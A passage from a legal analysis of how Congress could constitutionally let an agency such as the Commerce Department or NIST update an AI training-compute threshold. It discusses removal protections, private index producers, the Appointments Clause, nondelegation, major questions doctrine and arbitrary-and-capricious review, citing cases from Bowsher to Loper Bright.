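Congress can still create an independent body to help with its own work. The Supreme Court said so expressly in *Slaughter*, citing an earlier distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information for Congress. An efficiency index office could therefore sit in the legislative branch, like the Congressional Budget Office, whose director the President neither appoints nor removes. The office would publish the halving time each year and recommend a threshold. Congress could vote on the recommendation, or it could pass a statute requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consider it and explain any different choice.

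However, the office could not make the final decision. In *Bowsher*, the Comptroller General reviewed estimates of the federal deficit and specified the cuts that the President then had to order. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General. The Court found that he was executing the law because he had to judge facts and interpret the statute, and it rejected the argument by the law's defenders that his task was essentially mechanical. An efficiency index requires at least as much judgment. If a statutory formula automatically turned the index into a binding threshold, an office outside the President's control probably could not produce the index. The draft formula discussed earlier avoids this problem because it relies on NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

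An office in the legislative branch would also have trouble getting data. Some developers would refuse to share their training records. Congress can demand information to help it legislate, but an advisory office could not sue or fine a company for withholding it. The office would have to rely on voluntary reports, congressional subpoenas, or data that an executive agency collected.

An earlier draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department by statute, with a director chosen by the Secretary and a mandate to write voluntary guidelines, according to Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Such a center could work closely with developers and measure efficiency well, but the Secretary could replace a director who published an inconvenient index.

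Even well-established statistics face that risk. In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau's career staff kept producing the monthly figures under its published methods. Career staff and published methods are also the protections Congress can most easily provide for an efficiency index.

### Protecting the staff and the schedule

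Civil service law gives ordinary federal employees considerable protection against dismissal but excludes certain people in policy-making positions. Gorsuch pointed out in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Presidents can extend their control by moving more jobs into the excluded group, and that a 2026 rule moved "tens of thousands" of positions. Congress could legislate that the analysts who run the tests and calculate the index do not hold policy-making positions.

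Protecting these analysts from removal would probably survive a court challenge. *Slaughter* concerned the leadership of an agency, and analysts who apply a published method decide little on the President's behalf. The argument would be weaker for a chief statistician who could choose a new method or decide which capability the index should track. Congress should leave those choices to officials whom the President can remove, and should protect the people who do the calculations.

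Fixed release dates and published methods don't limit the President's power to remove officials, so they raise no Article II problem. Besides the April 1 deadline in the draft formula, a statute could require NIST to publish its test results and computer code, and forbid other officials to see the index before its release. If the Secretary used a halving time of 12 months when the published data showed eight, any researcher could point out the difference. A President could still fire the head of NIST, but the successor would face the same deadline and data.

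These rules would make quiet manipulation much harder. They would do less to stop a Secretary from openly declining to lower the threshold, unless the statute required an update.

### A private index producer

Congress could also have a private organization, such as a university laboratory or a nonprofit, calculate the index. The President could not fire its employees. The private nondelegation doctrine limits this arrangement by allowing the government to take advice from private parties but not to let them govern.

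Two cases about coal set the limits on how much regulatory power Congress can give private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

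The Supreme Court applied this distinction to a calculation in *Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue, and every company pays that share of its own revenue, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. A private nonprofit adds up the revenue estimates and projects the expenses. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC had in effect given the nonprofit the power to set the charge.

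The Court disagreed, six to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules it must follow. The FCC can revise the company's projections before using them, and can change the result for 14 days after publishing it. The challengers complained that the FCC almost always accepted the projections. Justice Kagan wrote that this did not matter as long as the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval. The Court also rejected the lower court's theory that a valid delegation from Congress and valid help from a private company could be unconstitutional in combination.

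A compute statute could follow the same pattern. A nonprofit would publish its estimate of the halving time, and the Commerce Department would review it, correct it if necessary and issue the threshold. The department could accept the estimate every year without creating a constitutional problem. A statute that put the nonprofit's estimate into effect without official approval would be much riskier, particularly if AI developers controlled the nonprofit, because they would be setting rules for their competitors.

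The features that make the arrangement lawful also limit its independence, because they give the department control. An administration that disliked the index could revise it or replace the nonprofit's board. Requiring the nonprofit to publish its index before the department acts would provide some protection, because everyone could see what the department had changed. Similarly, the FCC's contractor must publicly report its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter begins.

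### Who may appoint the official

The Constitution's Appointments Clause further limits these designs. It covers officers, who hold a continuing government position and exercise significant authority. That would include anyone who can change a compute threshold by regulation. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the President alone, a court, or a department head appoint inferior officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises.

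The members of a fully independent threshold board would be principal officers because nobody would supervise them. Congress therefore could not let the Secretary of Commerce choose them, or the director of NIST, who does not even head a department. Congress could let either official choose the members of a purely advisory panel, because those members would not exercise significant authority.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who holds the rulemaking power (Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This is lawful only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer. That depends on whether the Secretary, whom the Senate confirms, can control what the Under Secretary does, not on the title.

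The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). A task force of volunteer medical experts decides which preventive services most health insurers must cover without charge. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members, who by statute must be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The Court held that they were inferior officers because the Secretary could remove them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. In 2021, it had found that the arrangement for patent judges violated the Appointments Clause because no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions.

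On this reasoning, the Under Secretary's appointment would probably be valid, because the Secretary can normally fire an official he or she appointed. A developer could still argue that the Act gives the rulemaking power to the Under Secretary alone. Congress could answer that argument by expressly letting the Secretary review and reverse a new threshold before it takes effect, but this would make the Under Secretary less independent. The alternative is for the President to nominate the Under Secretary and the Senate to confirm the nominee. The President could still fire the Under Secretary at will, but senators could question the nominee about the threshold in public before voting.

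## How much guidance Congress must give the agency

Congress has to tell any official who can change a compute threshold how to use that power. Supporters of congressional approval and supporters of agency rulemaking disagree about how much Congress can leave to the official's judgment.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a court can strike down a statute that gives an agency power with too little guidance, even if Congress plainly meant to give that power. Under the major questions doctrine, a court can conclude that Congress never gave the power, because the statute's wording was too unclear for something so important. Granting the power expressly therefore helps a great deal under the major questions doctrine, but it does not supply the guidance that the nondelegation doctrine requires.

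### The intelligible-principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But Congress may give an agency discretion in carrying out a law if the statute contains an "intelligible principle," a phrase from a 1928 tariff case. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court explained that judges generally look in the statute for the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The statute must also be clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law.

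Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. An agency needs very little guidance to define "country elevator," a type of grain storage facility, and much more to issue rules that affect the whole economy. A compute threshold that triggers safety reports from a few large developers is closer to the grain elevator definition, so it needs less guidance than a threshold that decides who needs a government license to train a model.

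The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations under this test, both in 1935 and both in the National Industrial Recovery Act. One let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, but gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, with little guidance beyond the general goal of reviving the economy. One such code, written by New York poultry butchers, often made it a crime to let customers choose individual chickens.

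The Court has since upheld some very loose instructions, including to set "just and reasonable" rates and to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". It also upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court has allowed delegation in criminal law too. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug on finding that this was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. A developer who challenged a compute statute for lack of guidance would have to overcome these precedents.

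### What the telephone case adds

The most useful recent precedent is the part of *Consumers' Research* about Congress's instructions to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The 1996 statute requires the FCC to collect "sufficient" contributions from telephone companies to support universal service, but sets no rate or maximum. The challengers argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress must set a numerical limit whenever it delegates the power to tax.

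On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court rejected, six to three, the argument that Congress must set a numerical limit on what the FCC can collect. Justice Kagan wrote that such a limit can be useless, since a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers' rule but leave the agency free to do almost anything. She wrote that a limit in words can be much tighter. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people, for example, has not done so by ordering 500 pizzas, so she read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

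The ceiling would have meant little if the FCC could define universal service however it wanted. The statute calls it an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC must establish periodically as technology advances. Kagan found this valid because the criteria stay the same. The FCC may fund only services that are essential, affordable and already widely used, and only for the groups Congress named. She noted that if Congress had defined the program as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago.

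A compute threshold could work in a similar way. Congress would specify the dangerous capability the law should cover, and the agency would lower the number of operations as developers needed less computation to reach it. The FRONTIER Act's "best calculated" standard also prohibits setting the threshold too low or too high. A threshold that covered dozens of harmless models would violate it, just as excessive contributions would violate the telephone statute.

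The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because anyone can check whether most households subscribe to a telephone service, but an agency has to predict whether a model presents a catastrophic risk. Two competent officials could look at the same evidence and set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and a court would struggle to say which had disobeyed Congress. A statute could reduce this problem by naming tests that show when a model has the capability in question.

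The FCC's evolving definition of universal service mainly determines what the contributions pay for. Congress itself required every interstate telecommunications carrier to contribute. The FCC can also make other providers contribute if the public interest requires it, but Kagan did not analyze that power separately. A new compute threshold always changes which models the law covers, and often which companies. A court might therefore want firmer criteria than it did for telephone subsidies, especially if the duties are heavy.

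The word "consider" could also cause trouble. The telephone statute requires the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and Kagan treated these as conditions that every service must meet. Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent that courts have long read "consider" to mean only that an agency must address a factor. The FRONTIER Act uses the same verb for its own list of factors, but a court could hardly read these as conditions, because one of them is inflation, which a threshold cannot "meet". The bill's real constitutional protection is the "best calculated" standard, which its sponsors should be careful not to weaken in negotiations.

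Kagan's majority opinion also declined to rule on provisions of the telephone statute that let the FCC fund additional services for schools, libraries and health care providers without applying the usual criteria, because nobody had challenged them specifically. If a compute statute gave careful criteria for changing the threshold but then let the agency designate "any other model" it chose, that clause would similarly lack criteria, and developers would probably challenge it first.

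### Gorsuch's two dissents

Gorsuch's dissent in *Consumers' Research*, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, applied the existing test because the challengers had not asked for a new one. He argued that greater powers need tighter limits and that taxation is among a government's greatest powers. Congress, he said, had therefore always set the rate of a domestic tax or, occasionally, a cap on the total collected. The FCC's rate had risen from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change in the statute. He also argued that the statute's many factors could not be meaningfully weighed against each other.

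A compute threshold raises no revenue, so his rule about tax rates would not apply to it. But he also wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions for regulating an entire industry than for designing a tax stamp. He defended numerical limits, even generous ones, because members of Congress would have to explain them to voters. On that reasoning, a statutory minimum of 10^24 operations would be valuable even if the agency never set the threshold that low, since members would have voted openly to let the law reach that far.

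Gorsuch (2019), in *Gundy v. United States*, had already described the stricter test he preferred. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register, but let the Attorney General decide whether and how it applied to about 500,000 people convicted before it passed. Successive Attorneys General gave different answers. Herman Gundy, one of the earlier offenders, faced ten years in prison for failing to register.

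The Court upheld the law five to three. According to the Supreme Court's syllabus (2019), four justices read the clause in light of its context and purpose and concluded that the Attorney General had to register earlier offenders as far as feasible. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but wrote that he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority wanted to, according to Reason. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined Gorsuch's dissent.

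Gorsuch argued that the framers made legislation difficult on purpose, to protect liberty and make clear whom voters should blame. He would still let Congress give the executive three kinds of work:

- Filling in details once Congress has made the policy. The Court had allowed officials to design tax stamps for margarine, and also to write rules protecting public forests.

- Finding facts that trigger a rule Congress has written. Congress once made the legality of the Brooklyn Bridge depend on whether the Secretary of War found that it would obstruct navigation.

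- Exercising powers that the Constitution already gives the executive, such as some powers over foreign affairs.

Recalculating a threshold is best classed as fact-finding. If Congress names the capability, the starting number and the arithmetic, the agency only has to find out how much less computation that capability now needs. Gorsuch accepted that such findings can involve intricate calculations. He thought the 1928 tariff law arguably passed his test for this reason, and in 2025 he stressed that the President could change the tariff only within numerical bounds and if he found specific facts.

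A new threshold is harder to describe as a detail because it determines whom the law covers. In *Gundy*, Gorsuch objected to letting the Attorney General make that choice. An agency is filling in a detail when it decides how developers should count operations across several training runs, but it is making policy when it lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 because its officials have become more worried about AI.

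The FRONTIER Act falls between these cases. Congress would define catastrophic risk in some detail, but the Under Secretary would also consider costs and effects on companies. Gorsuch would ask whether the official only finds facts, whether the statute lists the facts to consider and the criteria for judging them, and above all whether Congress made the policy judgments. The bill does well on criteria but less well on the rest. But Gorsuch spoke fairly favorably of *Touby*, where the Attorney General had to weigh a drug's pattern of abuse and its risk to public health, so the bill might survive even his test.

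The bill would only let an official increase thresholds, which may help it here. Gorsuch suggested that Congress could have made all the earlier offenders register and let the Attorney General exempt individuals who posed no imminent hazard. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would only let an official release companies from duties that Congress had imposed. Reductions would impose duties on companies that Congress had left out, so if Congress also allowed them, it should set tighter factual criteria for reductions than for increases.

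Criminal penalties would make the delegation more vulnerable to challenge. Gorsuch was particularly troubled that the country's chief prosecutor could write the criminal law he enforced. If training an unreported model above the threshold were a crime, an agency that halved the threshold would expose more developers to prosecution. *Touby* suggests that Congress can allow this under current law. Congress could avoid most of the risk by using civil penalties, or by applying criminal penalties only above a threshold set in the statute.

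For now, Gorsuch is well short of a majority. Roberts joined his dissent in 2019, but in 2025 Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett all joined Kagan's opinion. Kavanaugh wrote separately to defend the intelligible-principle test, partly because a stricter one could limit the President's power to carry out laws. He added that the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine had already reduced many of the concerns about broad delegations. Gorsuch replied that no rule of interpretation helps when Congress gives away its power "clearly and unmistakably". An express delegation over compute thresholds would do that, so his objection would have to rest on the Constitution.

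### When a lower threshold becomes a major question

According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia*, although it had applied the idea before. The Court wrote that in extraordinary cases an agency must show clear authorization from Congress, and that a "merely plausible textual basis" is not enough (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022).

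The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had always taken this to mean measures that made an individual plant run more cleanly. The plan also counted shifting production from coal to gas and renewables across the grid, which would have cut coal's share of electricity from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

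Six justices held that the EPA lacked this power. The agency had found a transformative new authority in vague words it had rarely used since 1970, and had used them to adopt a kind of program Congress had repeatedly rejected. It had also admitted that managing the electricity grid was outside its traditional expertise. But the opinion gives lower courts little help in deciding which other questions are major, as the Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA* argues.

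In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The law allowed him to "regulate" importation, and he had used it to raise total tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

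More than three justices still accept the doctrine. The dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had all joined *West Virginia*, and Kavanaugh's dissent argued for an exception for foreign affairs. A domestic rule about which AI developers must report to the government would probably not qualify for that exception, so six justices might apply the doctrine to it. The other three would probably reach many of the same results by reading the statute closely.

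The government might argue that AI thresholds concern national security, an area where, as Kavanaugh has noted, the Court has never applied the major questions doctrine. That argument would be stronger for controls on exporting models than for safety reports from American companies. An agency also could not argue that catastrophic risk is so serious that courts should read its powers generously. Roberts rejected a similar argument about emergencies in *Learning Resources*, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine".

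Ordinary updates under an express power should survive the major questions doctrine. Suppose Congress authorized the Secretary of Commerce to raise or lower a reporting threshold, and the Secretary cut it from 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^25 after a year. The agency would be using a new power for its stated purpose, and the additional companies would mostly have to write reports. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine in cases with far larger stakes, such as canceling $430 billion in student debt or imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers.

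Lowering a threshold is much more likely to raise a major question if it brings many companies into a licensing system. The Clean Air Act required permits for sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The EPA wanted to apply this requirement to greenhouse gases, which would have covered millions of small sources, so it raised the figure to 100,000 tons for those gases. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court refused to assume that Congress had given the EPA such vast permitting power, and it held that the agency could not rewrite a number in the statute to make the result manageable.

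A compute threshold of 10^24 could produce a smaller version of that problem if every developer above it needed a license before training. Universities and ordinary software companies might need a federal agency's permission to build models that nobody considers dangerous. The statute's general power to "update" the number might not be clear enough to authorize such a requirement. Congress could prevent the dispute by setting separate thresholds for reporting and licensing. The agency could lower the reporting threshold, but the licensing threshold would change only by statute or within a narrow range.

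An agency would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if it had no AI statute and created a threshold under an old law about industrial production or trade. That would closely resemble *West Virginia*, particularly if Congress had considered bills on AI thresholds and declined to pass them.

### Three ways to write the clause

The table compares three possible clauses, assuming that each belongs to a statute about catastrophic risk from AI.

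| Clause | Current nondelegation test | Gorsuch's stricter test | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Secretary shall update the threshold "as appropriate" | Probably valid if the rest of the statute gives guidance | Probably invalid | Safe for modest changes, doubtful for very large ones |
| The Secretary shall update it by regulation under listed criteria | Very likely valid | Uncertain | Safe for most changes, if the clause expressly allows reductions |
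| The threshold follows a formula within numerical limits | Almost certainly valid | Probably valid if Congress chooses the capability | Little room for a challenge |

**"As appropriate."** Whether this clause gives the agency enough guidance depends on the rest of the statute. If Congress had defined catastrophic risk and stated that the threshold should separate risky models from harmless ones, a court could use those provisions to interpret "appropriate", as courts have done with "public interest". If the statute contained only a number and a list of duties, a court would have nothing to interpret the word by, and the clause would start to resemble the 1935 oil law. The clause would probably fail Gorsuch's test in either statute, because a new administration could change the number according to its own view of AI.

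The word "update" also suggests keeping something current. That clearly includes a reduction that matches a published index, but much less obviously a hundredfold cut. In the student debt case, the Court refused to read "waive or modify" as a power to cancel loans on a vast scale, and a developer could make a similar argument about "update".

Well-written criteria would require the Secretary to set the threshold at the level necessary to cover models with a specified dangerous capability, and no lower. They would name the efficiency index and capability tests as the main evidence. The word "necessary" limits the agency in both directions, as "sufficient" does in the telephone statute. The criteria should also rank any competing aims, such as sparing small companies. Otherwise the agency would make a tradeoff that Gorsuch would reserve for Congress.

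To address the major questions doctrine, the clause should state that the Secretary may "raise or lower" the threshold and that new developers may become subject to the law as a result. Congress could easily add those words, and they would counter the claim that nobody expected the law to expand.

When Congress sets a formula and limits, it decides the policy, and the agency takes measurements and applies the formula. Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that when Congress has delegated power over tariffs, it has done so explicitly, often capping the rate at 15 or 50 percent, limiting its duration, or requiring an investigation first. This supports this approach, because a threshold that can move only between 10^24 and 10^26, and only after NIST publishes an index, follows the same pattern.

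Numerical limits alone would not be enough. A clause that let the Secretary pick any number between 10^24 and 10^26 would have the weakness Kagan found in the $5 trillion tax, because the Secretary would have no guidance on which number to choose. The formula provides that guidance, as long as Congress also chooses the capability that the index tracks.

The criteria clause is probably the best choice under current law, because it leaves the agency more room to adapt. If the Court seemed likely to adopt Gorsuch's test, the formula would become more attractive. Congress could also combine the two by making the formula the default and letting the Secretary depart from it within fixed limits after making specified findings.

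### Rulings that would settle the question

*Consumers' Research* did not decide whether the Court should replace the intelligible-principle test. To settle that question, a majority would have to adopt or reject Gorsuch's test in a case where an agency chooses which private parties a regulatory law covers. If the majority adopted it, a statute that tells an agency to act "as appropriate" could be struck down, and a statute with listed criteria would survive only if those criteria left the agency mostly to find facts.

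A new challenge to the telephone provisions that Kagan left undecided would be a smaller step but still informative. If the Court struck them down for lack of criteria, it would be the first such ruling since 1935, and Congress would have good reason to remove any open-ended power from a compute statute, even if the Court kept the existing test.

The most useful ruling on the major questions doctrine would involve an agency that had express power to reset a threshold and used it to regulate far more companies than Congress had expected. If the Court held that the express wording was sufficient, Congress would need only a short clause authorizing the Secretary to raise or lower the threshold, along with an intelligible principle. If the Court still required clearer permission because the change was so large, Congress would have to state in the statute how far the threshold may fall.

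## What a court would review in a recalculated threshold

Even if Congress clearly lets an agency change a compute threshold and gives it enough guidance, the agency may have to defend each new number in court.

Suppose Congress has told the Secretary of Commerce to set the threshold by regulation at the level necessary to cover models with a specified dangerous capability, starting from 10^26 operations. Two years later, NIST's index shows a halving time of eight months, which gives a threshold of 1.25 × 10^25. The Secretary worries that the index misses some secret training methods, subtracts 20 percent as a safety margin, and issues a threshold of 10^25.

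### Law, fact and policy in one update

| Question | Type | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| May the Secretary lower the threshold, and does "necessary" allow a safety margin? | Law | The court, independently |
| How fast did training efficiency improve? | Fact | The Secretary, if the record reasonably supports the finding |
| Which method should the Secretary use, and how large a margin? | Policy | The Secretary, if the reasons hold up |

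For a threshold set through notice and comment, a court would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to both facts and policy.

The court has to settle the legal questions first. Bolinder (2026), a law professor who argued against the government at an earlier stage of *Loper Bright*, warns judges not to skip to asking whether the agency was reasonable. The Secretary's reading of "necessary" would count only as far as it persuaded the court, and appeals courts disagree about how much weight such readings deserve. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025), the Fourth Circuit has required a lower court to weigh the agency's view, while the Fifth Circuit has questioned whether doing so adds anything.

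A court might read "necessary" to allow a margin that reflects real measurement error but not one meant only to cover more companies. Congress could prevent that dispute by borrowing language from the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

Some questions mix law and fact. If the statute covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the index follows scores on a biology exam, a court would have to decide whether the exam measures what Congress meant. In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions. In one case it accepted an agency's conclusion that a railroad was not a coal "producer", because Congress had specifically assigned that decision to the agency. *Loper Bright* described this deference as limited to fact-bound determinations and inconsistently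 applied, so the Secretary could not count on it. Congress could name the tests in the statute or expressly let NIST choose them.

### What makes a technical decision arbitrary

The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and it expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of them. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit and repealed the requirement.

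All nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Justice Byron White's opinion lists four mistakes that normally make a rule arbitrary. Each could occur in a threshold update:

- The agency relies on a factor Congress did not intend. The Secretary might raise the threshold to help a company that the White House favors.

- It ignores an important part of the problem. The index might leave out computation that models use after training, although commenters showed that this now matters more.

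- Its explanation contradicts the evidence. The Secretary might announce a halving time of eight months when every test in the record shows 12 to 16.

- Its conclusion is too implausible to count as expert judgment. The Secretary might treat one unusually efficient model as proof that every developer's costs had fallen sixtyfold.

White gave the agency more discretion on technical questions. Surveys showed that drivers used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones, but the surveyed cars would not start with the belt undone, and their buyers were not typical. He wrote that the agency could decide whether those results applied to the whole country. It could also act on incomplete data, as long as it explained the evidence it had rather than just citing "substantial uncertainty". The Court split five to four on this last point. The majority thought the agency had dismissed the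 benefits of detachable belts too quickly, while Justice William Rehnquist found its explanation adequate.

Courts apply the same standard whether an agency tightens or relaxes a rule. An agency that changes its approach must explain why, so an update that follows last year's method is easier to defend than one that adopts a new method.

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court had been much more accommodating in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the Commission had disclosed that zero release was uncertain and had deliberately overestimated other releases in the same analysis. It added that judges must generally be at their "most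 deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

*Baltimore Gas* helps an agency that has to predict training efficiency from incomplete data. It also suggests that the agency should estimate the halving time as accurately as possible, disclose the uncertainty, and justify any safety margin separately. An agency that chose a short halving time to be cautious, without saying so, would be presenting a policy choice as a measurement.

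An agency doesn't need perfect data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's changes to its media ownership rules, although the Commission had little information on how they would affect minority and female ownership. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to carry out their own statistical studies.

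### Comments the agency fails to answer

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, shows how an agency can lose a technical case by leaving a question unanswered. The EPA had proposed a single plan for 23 states to reduce ozone pollution that drifted across their borders. It set the pollution controls at the point where more spending would bring little further improvement. Commenters warned that this point might change if some states dropped out. Courts then blocked the plan in 12 states that accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions it targeted.

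The EPA had added a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained, but it never explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, said that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The Court suspended the plan for the challengers while their case continued, and refused to consider an explanation the EPA had published after issuing the rule. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the number of states did not appear to affect the EPA's method, but the government had not made that argument.

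A threshold could have the same weakness if the agency measured efficiency in one group of models and applied the result to another. Suppose NIST calculated its halving time from the largest training runs, and a commenter argued that smaller models had improved more slowly. The agency might have a good answer, but it would have to give it in the final rule. It would not have to discuss every combination of model sizes, because Gorsuch limited his ruling to concerns like the one the commenters had raised.

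Justice Kavanaugh was much more deferential to the agency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Federal regulators had approved an 88-mile railroad in Utah after a 3,600-page environmental study. An appeals court rejected the study for not fully analyzing the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, although three of the eight participating justices did not join Kavanaugh's reasoning. He wrote that courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a study if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

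That case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to reach any particular decision. A compute statute would limit the decision itself, so a developer could fairly argue that a court should review the agency's decision more closely. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the majority clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one. But Kavanaugh, citing *Baltimore Gas*, described deference to scientific predictions as "black-letter administrative law", and that passage should help agencies in other fields.

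He also cited *Loper Bright* for the rule that judges decide what a statute means. This partly answers whether *Baltimore Gas* is compatible with *Loper Bright*, a question raised in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). The two cases are compatible as long as judges keep predictions separate from statutory meaning, but they could conflict over a mixed question, such as whether a biology exam measures the capability Congress named.

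### How agencies have fared since Loper Bright

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation, and counts a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
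|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading without finding discretion | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

In a 2017 study that Goodwin and Holm use for comparison, agencies won 77.4 percent of cases under Chevron deference. The fall to 57 percent is large, but the two studies cover different cases, and agencies may have defended different kinds of rules.

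The 89 percent figure matters most for a compute threshold, because an express delegation is the clearest way to give an agency discretion. But it comes from only 18 cases, and even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 97 percent. Judges also decided which cases belonged in the group, and a judge who liked a rule may have been more willing to find discretion. The figure covers only the legal question, so an agency in that group could still have lost because it explained its decision badly.

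The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supported ending *Chevron* deference, accepts the overall numbers but sees them as evidence that courts are doing their job. Its main legal objection is to Goodwin and Holm's suggestion that *Loper Bright* requires judges to find an ambiguity before looking for the best reading. The Foundation's interpretation of the opinion is the better one. It also warns that determined judges could bring back something like *Chevron* by finding delegations too easily, but it agrees that real delegations leave agencies with policy discretion.

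Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax litigator, gave a similar overall rate in January 2026, when she told a conference that agencies were still winning around 60 percent of cases (Shaw, 2026, *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*). Shaw gives no sample or time period for that figure, so it only roughly supports the study. At the same event, a Treasury lawyer said that his department now explains its legal authority at the start of each rule, and an agency updating a threshold could easily do the same.

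Individual cases show how much a statute's wording matters. The Labor Department has express power to define an overtime exemption. That power was enough to defend a minimum salary in one Texas case, but not a much higher minimum with automatic updates in another. The Food and Drug Administration had no comparable express power to decide whether tests that a laboratory develops for its own use are medical "devices". A federal judge struck down its rule on those tests in 2025, although a court might well have upheld it under Chevron, according to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*.

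Congress does not need a set phrase to delegate. Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy* that none of the statutes cited in *Loper Bright* uses one.

### The efficiency index as evidence

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of training efficiency. It applies a statistical model to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, separating the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

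An agency that used only those figures to set a threshold for 2028 would be vulnerable to a court challenge. The data end in 2023, before developers began training models extensively to reason through problems step by step. The study also measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable, but the study did not measure how much computation it takes to build a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

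*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Experiments that removed important inventions from small models explained less than a tenfold gain. Counting other inventions from the research literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

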